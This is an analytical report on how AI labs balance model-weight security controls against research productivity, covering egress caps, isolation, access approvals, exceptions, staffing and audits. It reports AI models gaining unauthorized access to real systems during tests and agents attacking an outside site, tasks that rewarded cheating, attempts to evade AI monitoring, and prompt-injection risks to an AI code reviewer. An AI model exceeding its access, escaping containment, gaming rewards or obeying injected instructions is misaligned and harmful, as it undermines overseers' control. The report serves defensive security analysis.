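The lab can easily send outside collaborators charts, tables and short code files. A fine-tuned model is harder to share because it may be as large and as sensitive as the original. The lab can instead let collaborators query it through an API or give them accounts on machines inside the boundary. Greenblatt proposed something similar for the lab's own staff, who would work on servers beside the model, with a cap on what leaves those servers too. According to Anthropic's *Previous goals*, the company considered a pilot in February 2026 in which all work with its models, including training, would use APIs instead of raw weights. The pilot was on a list of candidates, and in April the company chose two other projects.

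An egress limit needn't slow internet access from a research machine. Installing a package means downloading a lot and uploading very little, so a cap on uploads hardly affects it.

### Offline by default

OpenAI reportedly has a stricter rule, which keeps internal systems offline unless someone approves a connection. The Decoder describes it as a way to protect the weights but doesn't explain which systems it covers, who gives approval or how long approval takes.

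Under this rule, researchers cannot install a package unless the lab provides an internal store of approved ones. Scripts that send progress reports to an outside website stop working, and so do coding agents that look up documentation online.

In return, the rule also protects passwords and research ideas, which are too small for an egress limit to catch, because malware on an offline machine can't easily send them out. But if the lab lets a research cluster reach an outside code-hosting site, an intruder may be able to upload the weights there, so the lab also needs to cap the data leaving through approved connections.

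Labs also have to make sure that systems meant to be offline actually are. In July 2026 Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during safety tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the models' internet access to a misconfiguration in a third party's test environment. A security team can look for such mistakes by regularly trying to connect to outside networks from machines that shouldn't be able to reach them.

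### From preliminary limits to isolated networks

In May 2025, Anthropic called its limits on outbound data preliminary and expected to lower them until even an attacker deep inside its systems would find it very difficult to steal the weights undetected. The February 2026 report no longer uses the word "preliminary" and lists the limits first among its notable controls. But it claims only that they make large-scale theft "more time-consuming and detectable", as almost any cap would. Anthropic gives no rates and doesn't say which systems the limits cover. Withholding the exact cap is understandable because it would help a thief plan, but outsiders can't tell whether the company has reached its 2025 goal.

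Anthropic also described egress limits as a step towards air-gapped networks, which have no connection to the outside. In the formula, R falls to zero, so the time needed to steal data over the network becomes infinite. A thief then has to carry the data out of the building, which makes guards and searches much more important.

Anthropic originally wanted its prototype isolated environments to have a few tightly limited remote connections and matching physical security. It put little effort into physical security and mostly used the prototypes to run real workloads and measure how much isolation slows the work. By October 2026 it had listed the controls that isolation would need and begun introducing them in its working systems. If any of the models it plans to run in isolation serve outside customers, the isolation can't be a complete air gap, and any remaining connection will need its own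 egress limit.

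## How security teams and researchers fit the controls to the work

Anthropic was concerned about lost productivity well before it built isolated networks to measure it. In May 2024, while still developing the ASL-3 standard, it wrote that meeting the standard would require changing every aspect of employees' daily workflows. Its security team had therefore spent significant time building partnerships with other teams, especially researchers, so it could add strong controls to their tools while preserving their productivity.

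The company also reported that staff had welcomed the rule requiring a second person to approve access to weights. It credited their habit of reviewing one another's work in software engineering, research, communications and finance. That is plausible, since people used to waiting for a colleague to read their code are unlikely to resent waiting for one to approve their access. But this explains only the response to approvals. Researchers probably weren't used to asking before they ran a new program or moved a large file.

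Anthropic wrote this description itself and published it a year before first applying the standard. It includes no staff survey and no comparison of research output before and after the controls were introduced. It is good evidence of what the security team was trying to do, but weak evidence of what researchers thought of the finished controls.

Holden Karnofsky's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) gives a more mixed picture. Karnofsky led the 2026 rewrite of Anthropic's policy and was writing in a personal capacity. He thinks ASL-3 pushed the company to build up its security, but he recalls confusion about the goal. Some people believed that even a technically sophisticated employee with authorised access to the weights shouldn't be able to steal them, while others believed the company was aiming lower. A researcher who asked which attackers a slower tool was meant to stop could therefore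 have got different answers from two colleagues.

Karnofsky also thinks Anthropic would probably meet the lower bar without its limits on outgoing data. He still considers the limits a reasonable bet, but he worries that concentrating on a few prominent measures may have drawn effort away from the many small, "unsexy" improvements that help against all sorts of attack.

### Watching the work first

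Anthropic didn't describe what its partnerships involved, but a hypothetical case shows why they might help. Suppose the security team wants to stop researchers from copying weights to their own machines. If it blocks copying, the researcher who studies invented legal citations has to request access for every experiment. But if a security engineer first spends a day with her, he may find that nine in ten of her experiments need the same recordings from the same few layers. He can then build a tool that makes those recordings on the protected servers, and keep the slow approval process for the rest.

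Researchers have a selfish reason to take the secure route when it is faster. Anthropic followed this approach in its October 2024 plan for ASL-3, which was to give researchers "robust, user-friendly tooling without direct access to model weights". Ease of use matters for security because researchers will keep asking for the weights themselves if the tooling is clumsy.

OpenAI had a similar problem with permissions. Companies usually bundle permissions into roles, and an employee who can't tell which narrow role covers the file she needs will ask for a broad one that certainly does. OpenAI's *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (2024) describes AccessManager, a service the company built in which staff search for the resource they want and GPT-4 suggests specific roles that would open it. Researchers no longer have to understand the permission system, and they end up with less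 access than they might otherwise have requested. The person making the request checks the suggestion, and a second person checks it again if the role needs further approval, so a wrong suggestion doesn't grant access by itself.

OpenAI appears to want identity and access systems to attract users as well as enforce rules. In its job advertisement for an *Engineering Manager, Identity and Access Platform*, the company seeks someone with a record of turning infrastructure problems into platforms that research and other teams adopt. The advertisement shows only what the company hopes for.

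Asking people beforehand can also improve the goals. Karnofsky says that when Anthropic drew up its 2026 safety roadmap, the staff working on it asked who each project would need and whether those people thought it was doable. He believes people work hardest towards a target that is ambitious but within reach. Anthropic shares the unredacted roadmap with all full-time employees, so researchers can at least see which changes are coming.

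### Strict rules for a few things

OpenAI sets access rules for each resource separately in AccessManager, which should mean approvers handle fewer minor requests. Access to storage that holds model weights requires approval from several people, and permissions for sensitive resources expire unless someone renews them. Rules for other resources can be looser. OpenAI also adds a layer of isolation to some higher-risk tasks, so any slowdown it causes doesn't affect ordinary experiments.

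Automation helps most where nobody needs to exercise judgement. OpenAI's systems compare its research infrastructure with the approved configuration at every change, usually several times a day. Anthropic planned to cut off laptops that had missed a critical update until they installed it. Neither control requires a security engineer to email researchers. But when someone requests access to model weights, a colleague still has to decide whether the request makes sense.

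Labs can also introduce a control in stages. Anthropic did this with its limits on outgoing data, which gave it time to find legitimate traffic that a tight cap would block. The weakness is that machines stay exposed until the control reaches them. At OpenAI, malware reached two laptops that had not yet received its new package rule. A team that has to go slowly should probably start with the machines whose compromise would do the most damage, even if their owners object the most.

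OpenAI worked in the opposite order in the summer of 2026, after its own AI agents attacked Hugging Face. It was trying to contain its models rather than stop thieves, but many of the controls are the same. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company paused its frontier models in research clusters wherever a run could execute code or use tools with internet access. It fairly quickly restored a more limited way to execute code, then examined each workload to decide whether it could resume.

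The strictest requirements applied to cyber-related work and to Astra, a forthcoming model that OpenAI thought might have critical hacking abilities. Safety and alignment research moved to the new environments first. That order makes sense, since a lab that pauses safety research to improve security has to justify that trade-off. On 18 August, a significant number of Astra workloads were still on hold, and OpenAI acknowledged "great cost and delays to frontier research".

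A general stop closes the gaps immediately and makes every team explain what it needs before it gets anything back, but it is also the approach researchers are most likely to hate. Introducing a control in stages seems better when the control addresses a known, moderate risk, while a general stop is easier to defend after an incident has shown that the existing barriers don't work.

OpenAI also involved researchers in responding to alarms. If its monitoring indicates that a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. A researcher may recognise at once that a strange burst of activity is her own experiment, which could save the security team hours of investigation. The deadline limits how long a run continues while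 researchers dispute an alarm.

### Claude as a code reviewer

Code review is the clearest case of Anthropic using AI to offset the burden of a new control. Each review the company added for ASL-3 takes a colleague's time and makes the code's author wait.

In May 2025, Anthropic said it was using Claude to supplement human review of routine changes, especially to less sensitive files. It singled out re-reviews of small updates to changes that were already approved. Suppose a researcher gets approval for 200 lines of code and then corrects a misspelt variable name. Requiring a new approval guards against an attacker who gets a harmless change approved and then adds a malicious line, but it also means a colleague has to return to the code because of one word. Claude can compare the two versions and point out that only the name has changed.

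Anthropic didn't say whether Claude could approve such an update alone or only advised a person who did. If Claude could approve it alone, Claude is one of the security controls, whereas an advisory role only reduces how much the reviewer has to read. Even then, a tired reviewer may treat Claude's advice as a decision.

Anthropic claimed that its code-change measures strengthened its defences "without significantly reducing engineering velocity". The claim covers signed commits, extra reviews and team ownership as well as Claude's help, so it doesn't show how much Claude contributed. Anthropic gave no review times from before or after the change, no count of the updates Claude handled and no rate at which it missed dangerous code. Readers therefore have to take the company's word for the claim, including its judgement of what counts as a significant slowdown. The claim may well be true, since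 checking small edits is tedious work that language models do quickly.

Using a model to review code also brings new risks. In *The AI Security Landscape*, Meserole (2026) told a US House committee that AI agents fail in probabilistic, hard-to-predict ways that traditional security methods weren't designed to handle. Chris Meserole directs the Frontier Model Forum, an industry-supported body whose members include Anthropic and OpenAI. He was discussing agents in general, but his warning seems to apply to code review. An attacker who writes the code under review could include a comment with instructions for the model, much like the hidden text that made Copilot Chat leak private code.

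An attacker may also be able to practise by testing versions of a malicious change on a publicly available model. Submitting a hundred versions to a human reviewer would attract attention. If the model misses one malicious change in 50, an attacker who submits a single untested change has a 2% chance of success. One who first tests 100 versions in private has about an 87% chance of finding at least one that passes, if the results are independent. Real results wouldn't be fully independent, and a version that gets past the public model might not get past the lab's own setup, which has private instructions. Still, a reviewer's average error rate is a poor guide to how it performs against an attacker who has practised.

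Meserole recommends that, for higher-risk uses, no single agent should combine access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. An agent that reviews code needs the first two, because it reads the lab's code and has to treat each change as possibly hostile. It should therefore have no way to send data out except a narrow channel for returning its verdict. It then couldn't look up a new package online, and Meserole acknowledges that restricting agents makes them less usable. The lab should also use a fixed rule, rather than Claude's opinion, to decide which changes are routine. If a change affects a file that controls access to weights, a person should read it even when Claude finds nothing wrong.

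### Permission to break the rules

Some research won't fit even carefully designed controls. OpenAI said in 2024 that research can require rapid changes to infrastructure, and that it is sometimes "vital to allow exceptions with appropriate compensating controls". A compensating control is a substitute safeguard against the risk the exception creates. For example, a lab might receive experimental chips whose driver software isn't on the list of approved programs. The security team could let three machines run the driver for two weeks, provided the machines hold no real weights and can't reach the internet.

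Such an exception is harmless while its conditions hold, but it can outlast them. By the third week, the experiment may be running late, and nobody wants to interrupt it. By the third month, the engineer who requested the exception may have changed teams, and somebody may have connected the machines to the internet for an unrelated reason.

The average number of exceptions open at any time equals the rate at which the team grants them multiplied by how long they last. If a lab grants ten a month and each lasts six months, about 60 are open at once. Cutting the average duration to two weeks reduces that to five without refusing any requests. If exceptions never expire, the lab has 240 after two years, and some will combine in ways nobody considered when granting them separately. Short durations and automatic expiry therefore look more promising than being stricter about requests, which would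 mostly frustrate researchers with good reasons for asking.

Even a short exception can be costly if it relaxes the wrong rule, as LiteLLM's week of looser release approvals showed.

When Anthropic activated ASL-3 in May 2025, it listed "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses to our controls" among its remaining work. It also wanted better visibility of the metrics it used to make sure exceptions were resolved on time. An exception is a recorded permission, whereas a bypass can be any way round a control, including one the security team never agreed to. The company didn't say how many of either there were or which controls they affected. One exception for a server that holds weights might matter more than ten for office printers.

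This work was understandably unfinished. To close an exception without stopping the research, a security team usually has to build a supported way of doing the same thing. Anthropic's team was also introducing more than 100 new controls at the time. The company deserves some credit for mentioning the problem, but its list of controls describes how it meant its systems to work, and some of those systems worked differently on the day it activated the standard.

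Researchers can also defeat a rule without asking for an exception. Karnofsky warns that when people find a safety measure broadly unreasonable, they may work hard to meet its letter rather than its spirit. This is one insider's opinion about safety policies in general, and he doesn't give examples of researchers evading a security control. But a researcher who has to justify every request might paste in the same sentence each time, and her colleague might approve it within seconds, while the logs would still show full compliance.

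Frequent exceptions to the same rule may mean that the rule is wrong. In a minor case outside security, Anthropic finished a round of model tests three days after its three-month deadline because its teams were improving the tests. It then extended the interval to six months, arguing that rushed testing was worse. The extension may have been sensible, but a company can use the same reasoning to relax any rule it finds inconvenient, so someone outside the team that wants a looser rule should have to agree.

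Having to explain exceptions in writing may also discourage weak ones. Karnofsky says that after Anthropic published its account of ASL-3, staff considering changes to its misuse filters or exemptions for customers often pointed out that they would have to explain them in the next update. He thinks this generally discouraged changes that increased risk, but didn't rule any of them out. A security team could try something similar by regularly sending management a list of its open exceptions, oldest first, with a named person responsible for closing each one.

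## How much staff and research time the controls take

Security controls need staff to build and run them, take up researchers' time, and delay or prevent some research. Anthropic has published figures for the staffing. Its accounts of ASL-3 from 2024 and 2025 include no measurement of the time researchers lose, though simple arithmetic gives a rough estimate. Most of the evidence on delayed or prevented research comes from 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic both delayed other work to improve their security.

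### The security staff

Anthropic gave its first staffing figure in May 2024, while preparing for ASL-3, and its second a year later, when it activated the standard. In between, it stated in its policy how many people it expected to need.

| Document | Share of employees | Whom the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's account of May 2024 | About 8% | People "working on security-adjacent areas" |
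| Responsible Scaling Policy, version 2.2 | Roughly 5–10%, as an expectation | People "dedicated to security and security-adjacent work" |
| Anthropic's report of May 2025 | 5.2% | People in "security and security-adjacent roles" |

The share therefore seems to have fallen by about a third in the year Anthropic introduced its ASL-3 controls, but in 2024 the company had expected the share to grow as its models became more valuable to attackers.

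The number of security staff at Anthropic may have grown even though their share of employees fell. Neither document gives a headcount, but the number rose if the whole company grew by more than 54% between the two counts. For example, if the company had grown from a hypothetical 500 employees to 1,000, its security staff would have grown from 40 to 52.

The two counts may also cover different people. Anthropic attributed the 8% to "a surge of effort", and someone can work on a security-adjacent area for three months without having a security role. An engineer who spent the spring moving her team's tools to a new login system might have been in only the first count. Anthropic didn't say whom it included in either count, so the two figures are poor evidence of a trend.

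The definition matters because 5.2% is close to the bottom of the expected range. In a company of 1,000, moving three people out of the "security-adjacent" category would reduce the share to 4.9%. Anthropic said that 5.2% fulfilled its resourcing commitment, although the policy had described only a rough expectation. The company dropped that expectation and other criteria from its policy in February 2026.

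Even an exact count of security staff wouldn't measure how much staff time ASL-3 takes. Anthropic's security programme also protects customer data, cloud systems and unpublished research, and a company that sells software to large businesses would need many of these employees anyway. The count also probably leaves out much of the work that falls on other teams. For example, an engineer who spends two days repairing a training job broken by a new network rule would still be counted as research staff.

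### Six to twelve months for SL3

RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) specifies 262 controls. RAND designed the controls so that a lab could introduce them step by step within six to 12 months, or five to ten a week.

That pace is more manageable than it sounds, because a lab that already follows NIST's catalogue will have some of the controls in place. The others will take very different amounts of time. A security team can require encrypted disks on managed laptops fairly quickly. Removing researchers' direct access to the weights takes much longer, because the team first has to build an alternative for the researchers to use.

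RAND's range is a design target, and Anthropic's experience suggests that the upper end is more realistic. Anthropic was already working on ASL-3 in May 2024, and when it activated the standard in May 2025 it still had exceptions to close, even though ASL-3 requires less protection against insiders than SL3 does. But Anthropic was developing its standard while implementing it. A lab starting now could follow a published list, which ought to save some months of argument about what to build.

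### A rough estimate of lost time

Suppose a lab has 200 researchers, and each makes three requests a week to use weights, run a new program or move a large file. For each request, the researcher spends five minutes explaining what she needs, a colleague spends five minutes checking it, and approval arrives after an hour. She can do other work while she waits, but loses 15 minutes of that hour to switching between tasks.

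The hours lost each week are

H = N × r × (a + c + f × w) / 60

where N is the number of researchers, r is the number of requests each makes in a week, a is the time in minutes spent asking, c is the time spent checking, w is the wait and f is the fraction of the wait that the researcher can't use. Here each request costs 5 + 5 + 15 = 25 minutes. The lab handles 600 requests a week and loses 250 hours, or about 3% of the 8,000 hours that 200 people work in 40-hour weeks. That is like losing six researchers.

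The result depends mainly on the wait, and on whether she can do anything useful in the meantime.

| Time until approval | Lost per week if a quarter of the wait is wasted | Lost per week if all of it is wasted |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 113 hours (1.4%) | 150 hours (1.9%) |
| 1 hour | 250 hours (3.1%) | 700 hours (8.8%) |
| 4 hours | 700 hours (8.8%) | 2,500 hours (31%) |

Simplifying the form saves much less time than answering requests faster. Halving the ten minutes that the two people spend on each request saves 50 hours a week, while cutting the wait from an hour to five minutes saves nearly 140. A lab that wants to save researchers' time should therefore make sure an approver is always available.

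The 3% average can hide a serious problem for one team. Suppose 40 interpretability researchers make all 600 requests, or 15 each. Each of them then spends five hours a week asking and waiting, an eighth of their working time. If all 200 researchers share the checking, the other 160 lose only 15 minutes a week. A company-wide survey would probably find that most people hardly notice the controls, which would not reflect the burden on the 40.

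Counting lost staff hours also understates delay. If an experiment needs 20 approvals in sequence and each takes four working hours, it finishes two weeks late, even if the researcher does other useful work during every wait. For a project trying to meet a model's release date, that delay may matter more than the lost hours.

Slow approvals could even take up more staff time than the security team's work does. In a company of 1,000 people, a 5.2% security share is 52 employees, while the worst case in the table wastes the equivalent of 62 full-time researchers' hours. A lab in that position would save money by hiring more people to build tools and answer requests, even though its security share would rise. A low share of security staff is therefore weak evidence that security takes little staff time overall.

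All of these inputs are guesses, and a lab could replace most of them with data. A system that records each request and its approval already contains the waiting times. The fraction of the wait that researchers waste is harder to measure, because the lab has to ask them, and people who dislike a rule may exaggerate the time they lose to it. Still, a lab could publish its typical wait without helping a thief much. Publishing that number would make it easier to assess Anthropic's claim that its code-change rules didn't significantly slow its engineers.

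### What OpenAI stopped in August 2026

Requests take minutes. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI stopped some of its work for weeks.

OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, published on 7 August 2026, said the company couldn't rule out critical hacking abilities in its Astra model after a few days of internal tests and experts' assessments. OpenAI also paused internal activities that didn't meet stricter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) said this may have been the first public case of a frontier lab slowing down a model specifically because of cyber concerns.

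According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the company also paused certain frontier training, including some of Astra's, for two weeks in response to its agents' attack on Hugging Face. During the pause, it strengthened isolation, network controls, monitoring and alignment training. OpenAI then continued smaller work under tighter rules but held back some larger runs of reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its scores. It restarted a large reinforcement learning run on 28 August.

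If a lab stopped all research for two weeks, it would lose about 4% of a year, slightly more than the 3% in the example above. OpenAI probably lost less, because it stopped only part of its work and people whose runs were on hold could presumably analyse old results or write code. But a pause delays some projects more than others. The team waiting to train the company's next model loses the whole two weeks, and so does everyone who needs that model for their own experiments.

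OpenAI gave two reasons for its stricter approach, the Hugging Face incident and signs that Astra might be capable of dangerous hacking. Neither reason was about keeping out thieves. Fortune (2026) describes one of the remedies as isolating test environments further so that AI systems can't escape and infiltrate other companies. Better isolation also makes it harder to get the weights out, so OpenAI may have gained some protection against theft as well. But its experience mostly shows how much staff and research time it takes to add barriers in a hurry after something has gone wrong.

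### Anthropic's 150 engineers

In early April 2026, Anthropic's security team began directing a company-wide effort to strengthen the company's defences. The effort took priority over other work, including research, where necessary. Anthropic temporarily reassigned roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. Researchers also moved temporarily from pretraining (the first main stage of training a model) and reinforcement learning to safeguards and security, and product teams paused most new features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its earlier work, and most had done so by early summer.

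Anthropic didn't say how long each engineer stayed on the effort. If the average was 12 weeks, the 150 engineers spent about 35 working years on it, not counting the researchers' time. The imaginary lab with 200 researchers would take more than five years to lose that much time to its 25-minute requests. The comparison is crude, since Anthropic is a larger company and its engineers were also working on reliability and privacy, but it suggests that occasional large projects may take more staff time than the daily friction people complain about.

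Neither of the earlier staffing shares would have reliably measured this effort. A count of security roles might leave out all 150 engineers, and a count of people working on security-adjacent areas might include them in May but no longer do so by August.

Anthropic was again worried about more than ordinary thieves. It said its exposure was growing faster than its defences because Claude Mythos Preview was capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers, the company's own use of autonomous agents had outgrown its usual ways of controlling access, and the company was adding new infrastructure quickly. It also worried that its models might hack their way out of its systems, or that somebody might misappropriate a model and use it to attack those systems. Most of this work came before the incidents Anthropic reported in July, so it wasn't a reaction to them.

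Some of Anthropic's changes would still hinder a criminal gang. The company reduced the number of people and automated accounts with standing access to systems that hold weights or customer data. It also set its computing clusters to block all outgoing traffic by default. Part of the staff time therefore went to weight security, but readers can't work out how much from the published account.

Other interruptions at Anthropic in 2026 don't count towards the time these security controls take. In April the company froze changes to its reinforcement learning environments, the simulated tasks on which models practise, for about a month because some tasks rewarded cheating or had other faults. It flagged more than 10% of the tasks for repair. After the July incidents it paused the riskier environments for several weeks, along with outside hacking tests of unreleased models, to control the models'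 own behaviour.

Research that the controls discourage is harder to measure than delays. A researcher who expects to wait a day for an answer to an access request may not bother to make one, and a new employee may choose a topic that doesn't require access to weights. The lab's records of refused requests don't include this lost work, so an estimate based on them will be too low, probably most of all for exploratory work.

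### What stricter levels would cost

The non-state standards leave much of a researcher's day recognisable, but protection against governments would change it far more. Ryan Greenblatt gives two examples of what that protection would require. A randomly selected second person would have to inspect all of a researcher's code and commands in detail whenever she wanted to do anything beyond basic work with the model weights. The office and the data centre would have no connection to the internet.

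The first example takes a lot of staff time even in a small lab. Suppose 40 of the 200 researchers work directly with the weights for 20 hours a week, and inspecting their code takes half as long as writing and running it. The inspectors then spend 400 hours a week, compared with 250 for all the requests in the earlier example. They also need to understand the research well enough to spot something malicious in it, so many of them would have to be researchers too. Choosing inspectors at random makes it harder for two thieves to approve each other's code, but the inspector may then know nothing about the project and take longer.

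The draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* gives some reason to doubt Greenblatt's view that stronger physical security wouldn't cause much difficulty. It puts every machine with access to the protected network in a hardened room without wireless devices and, wherever safety codes allow, without windows. Only people with the highest internal clearance could enter unescorted, and two authorised people would have to be present at all times, so someone who wanted to check an experiment on a Sunday evening would need a colleague to come in too.

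*Implications of the AI security gap*, an essay by a member of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, makes the broadest case that security that could withstand state attackers would slow research a lot. Researchers would have to wait for approval to run experiments and use tools, and to regain access if a false alarm locked them out of their workspace. They might be unable to export large results, because these could reveal too much about the weights. They would have fewer colleagues to talk to and see fewer results from other teams. The essay also predicts that people would enjoy their work less, which could slow a company that relies on enthusiasm.

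A lab would also need staff time to replace the small outside programs its researchers use with its own versions. It would have to hire more engineers to write them, and each would be another possible insider threat. The replacements might also contain more undiscovered flaws, because more people have looked for flaws in widely used programs.

Strict security may hinder safety research more than other work. Much safety research consists of testing the most capable model available, for example by trying to get past the systems that monitor it, and strict security prevents wide access to that model. A lab can partly offset this by giving safety researchers priority when it builds controlled interfaces and decides which requests to answer first. If it doesn't deliberately set priorities, it will probably favour whichever team brings in the most money.

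The essay also warns that researchers would lose much of the help they get from the newest models, because a lab couldn't trust those models inside its secure systems. It admits that this loss might not seem large at the time. By April 2026, Anthropic was using so many autonomous agents that it had to rethink how it monitored them. Barring such agents from sensitive work would now reduce a lab's research capacity far more than it would have in 2025.

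The essay contains no measurements, so "a lot" is one informed person's judgement. The essay still describes the slowdown as a minimal sacrifice for a company whose technology might cause extreme harm. Someone could accept every burden it lists and still disagree about whether the security is worth it overall.

The SL5 draft is meant to reduce the staff and research time that security controls take. Its stated goal is to combine strong security with operational effectiveness, and the group behind it says it accounts for competitive pressure and the need to innovate quickly. Security staff from frontier labs, including OpenAI and Anthropic, took part, and they presumably know what researchers will tolerate.

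The draft's main method is to separate two kinds of work. Systems with direct access to the weights sit in small, strictly controlled enclaves, where only tested and signed code may run. The enclaves sit inside a larger offline network, where researchers and AI systems can try out code that hasn't had full human review, as long as it runs in confined environments.

This arrangement would suit somebody testing a new way to clean training data. It would be much harder for the interpretability researcher who studies invented legal citations, because her work has to run inside an enclave, where the draft bans interactive coding. She could no longer change a line of code and immediately see the new results. Each change would have to go through testing and signing before she could run it.

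Large training runs would also become harder to arrange. Each enclave must be in a single building, and any transfer above its outgoing limit must go on encrypted physical media. The draft says this rule might make it infeasible to train one model across several distant sites. It lists the problem as an open question, with a request for creative solutions, so the goal of preserving productivity has not been fully met.

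Companies would also have to build new facilities. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes purpose-built sites for running finished models at SL5, with hardware that lets data pass in only one direction. *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* estimates that SL5 would take perhaps five years of research and development, plus massive investment. The group behind the SL5 draft is more optimistic and is aiming for 2028 or 2029.

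### Paying earlier or later

Investing early could make security cheaper in the end. The SL5 draft concentrates on measures that take years to put in place, such as buildings and security features in AI chips. A lab that waits until it urgently needs them can't buy them at any reasonable price. If it wants a feature in a future chip, it has to talk to the manufacturer while the chip is still being designed.

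The SL5 group wants labs to be able to switch to the highest security level within six months of deciding to do so. A lab could pay for the building and chips now and postpone most of the lost research time until its models justified the strictest rules. If they never did, the lab would have wasted money on construction but very little of its researchers' time.

Habits may also be harder to change later. *Implications of the AI security gap* argues that a strong security culture takes a long time to establish, especially at a company that didn't start with one. Anthropic gave a similar reason for applying ASL-3 early, saying it wanted to be ready before the protections became necessary and to start finding out what needed fixing.

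The events of 2026 offer some support for putting controls in place early. OpenAI had to stop training while it improved its isolation, and it might have lost less time if the barriers had already been there. Anthropic had started early and still had to reassign 150 engineers a year after activating ASL-3, though the early work may have made that effort smaller.

*Access to powerful AI might make computer security radically easier* argues that by the time weight security matters most, labs will have powerful AI systems to help with it. If so, labs may have reason to wait on some controls that now need a large staff, because those controls could later take much less staff time. For instance, an AI system that reliably inspected every command sent to the weights would remove most of the 400 hours a week in the example above, if the lab could trust the system.

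That argument is stronger for inspection and software repair than for construction. A capable model may review code in seconds, but the lab still has to pour concrete and order chips. Labs should probably start early on anything with a long delivery time, and be slower to hire hundreds of people for checks that software may soon do. A lab that already holds valuable weights still can't postpone the basic controls, because the weights could be stolen before better tools arrive.

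## Whether the labs meet the standard

A lab can spend all this time and money and still have a security gap that outsiders don't know about. Anthropic says it meets ASL-3, but it wrote that standard and judges its own compliance. Outsiders have to rely on the company's reports, occasional incidents and, since December 2026, press accounts of assessments that place both Anthropic and OpenAI around RAND's SL3.

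### What auditors and hired attackers can show

SOC 2 Type 2 is an accounting firm's report on whether a company's chosen controls worked over a period of months. ISO 27001 sets requirements for managing information security, and ISO 42001 does the same for managing AI. Anthropic wrote in its February 2026 risk report that it had attempted to "broadly align" its security programme with all three. This statement describes how the company organises its work, and an auditor's report would add an independent check, though usually only of the systems and controls the company chose to include.

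Such checks are good at showing whether staff follow a routine, but they rely on samples. Suppose one in 100 requests for access to the weights skips the second person's approval. An auditor who draws 25 requests from the log will miss the problem 78% of the time. The auditor also won't normally ask whether the approver read the request, or try to steal anything.

Penetration testers try to break into a particular system by looking for flaws they can exploit, normally over a few days or weeks. In a broader attack exercise, the testers get a goal, such as reaching a decoy copy of the weights, and decide how to achieve it. The defenders often don't know the exercise is coming, so it also tests whether they notice the attack.

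A successful test attack shows that the lab certainly has a weakness, but a failed one is much weaker evidence that the lab is secure, because an attack that works half the time will still fail three times in a row one time in eight. Testers also have less time than real criminals. Three people working for three weeks put in nine person-weeks, while the ten-person group that SL3 is meant to stop puts in about 170 over four months. The chance of success also depends heavily on the attacker's resources. RAND (2024) estimated that an amateur might have less than a 20% chance of finding and exploiting an existing flaw in a model's machine-learning software, against more than 80% for the most capable states. A test result therefore means little without a description of the attacker the testers were imitating.

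In a design audit, experts read the plans and look for attack routes that have no defence. This can reveal a serious omission before anyone builds the system, but it can't show that the finished controls work.

| Evidence | What a good result shows | What it leaves open | What is public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certification | The chosen controls operated as described | Whether they would stop a determined thief | Anthropic's statement that it broadly aligns with three frameworks |
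| Penetration test | The testers found no usable flaw in one system | Other systems and longer attacks | Anthropic's 2024 plan to hire testers |
| Attack exercise | The defenders noticed or stopped a realistic attempt | Attackers with more time or a different route | A brief account of one outside test of Anthropic's AI monitoring |
| Design audit | No obvious route lacks a defence | Whether the defences work | A redacted study of AI data centres |
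| Outside review of a risk report | The evidence supports the company's conclusions | Anything the company left out of the evidence | No review requested by Anthropic's trust as of August 2026 |

In 2024, Anthropic planned to have a range of outside experts simulate sophisticated attacks, including theft by insiders and malicious code from suppliers, and to test its physical security. Its February 2026 account of model weight security contains no results from such tests. Anthropic has a reason to keep the details private, since describing a successful attack would help other attackers.

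A detection rate would reveal much less, and in the same February report Anthropic published some for a different defence, an AI supervisor that looks for harmful actions by Claude when employees use it to write code. The supervisor caught 91% of 187 staged attacks in one test and 98% of 46 in another. Outsiders would learn far more from a similar figure for staged attempts to copy the weights than from a list of controls.

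The outside test in the table also concerned the monitoring of AI models. According to a security blog's summary, ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a staff member from the testing organisation METR spent three weeks in February and March 2026 attacking Anthropic's monitoring system and found several new vulnerabilities, some of which Anthropic has since fixed. The test is useful evidence because the tester came from another organisation and the result was unflattering.

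TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* describes the data-centre study, which warned that attackers could steal models from today's top AI data centres. The study found that advanced sites still under construction, including OpenAI's Stargate project, were probably vulnerable too. TIME saw a redacted version and reported that the unredacted text had circulated inside the White House. Officials with the full text could examine the reasoning, but other readers have to take the redacted parts on trust.

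Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could commission something closer to a full review. Since April 2026 it has been able to request an outside review of a risk report and to approve the reviewers Anthropic selects. By mid-August it hadn't requested one, according to The Next Web. Anthropic did publish a review of its August report by its own model, Mythos 5, which had access to internal documents, messages and code. The review took 24 minutes and described one section as "more reassuring than the full record supports". Anthropic deserves credit for publishing that, but the review wasn't independent because Mythos 5 is Anthropic's own product.

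UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that Anthropic has addressed more than 18,000 internal vulnerabilities. The number shows that a lot of work has gone into security, but nobody can use it to estimate how hard the weights are to steal without knowing how serious the flaws were or how many remain.

### The dispute over data-centre staff

Anthropic offers Claude through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, so copies of the weights sit on machines that those companies own. Under ASL-3, Anthropic promised a high level of protection against corporate espionage teams. In 2025 a critic argued in an online discussion that Anthropic was breaching its own policy, because a cloud company's spies would have almost unlimited physical access to the machines if a senior executive there approved.

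The critic gave only a 6% chance that any of the three companies would consider an attack worth the risk within a year. Another participant objected that an attack would be a felony and would permanently damage the company. That is a good reason not to expect one, but the policy named corporate spies as attackers Anthropic would stop, and it made no exception for companies with a lot to lose.

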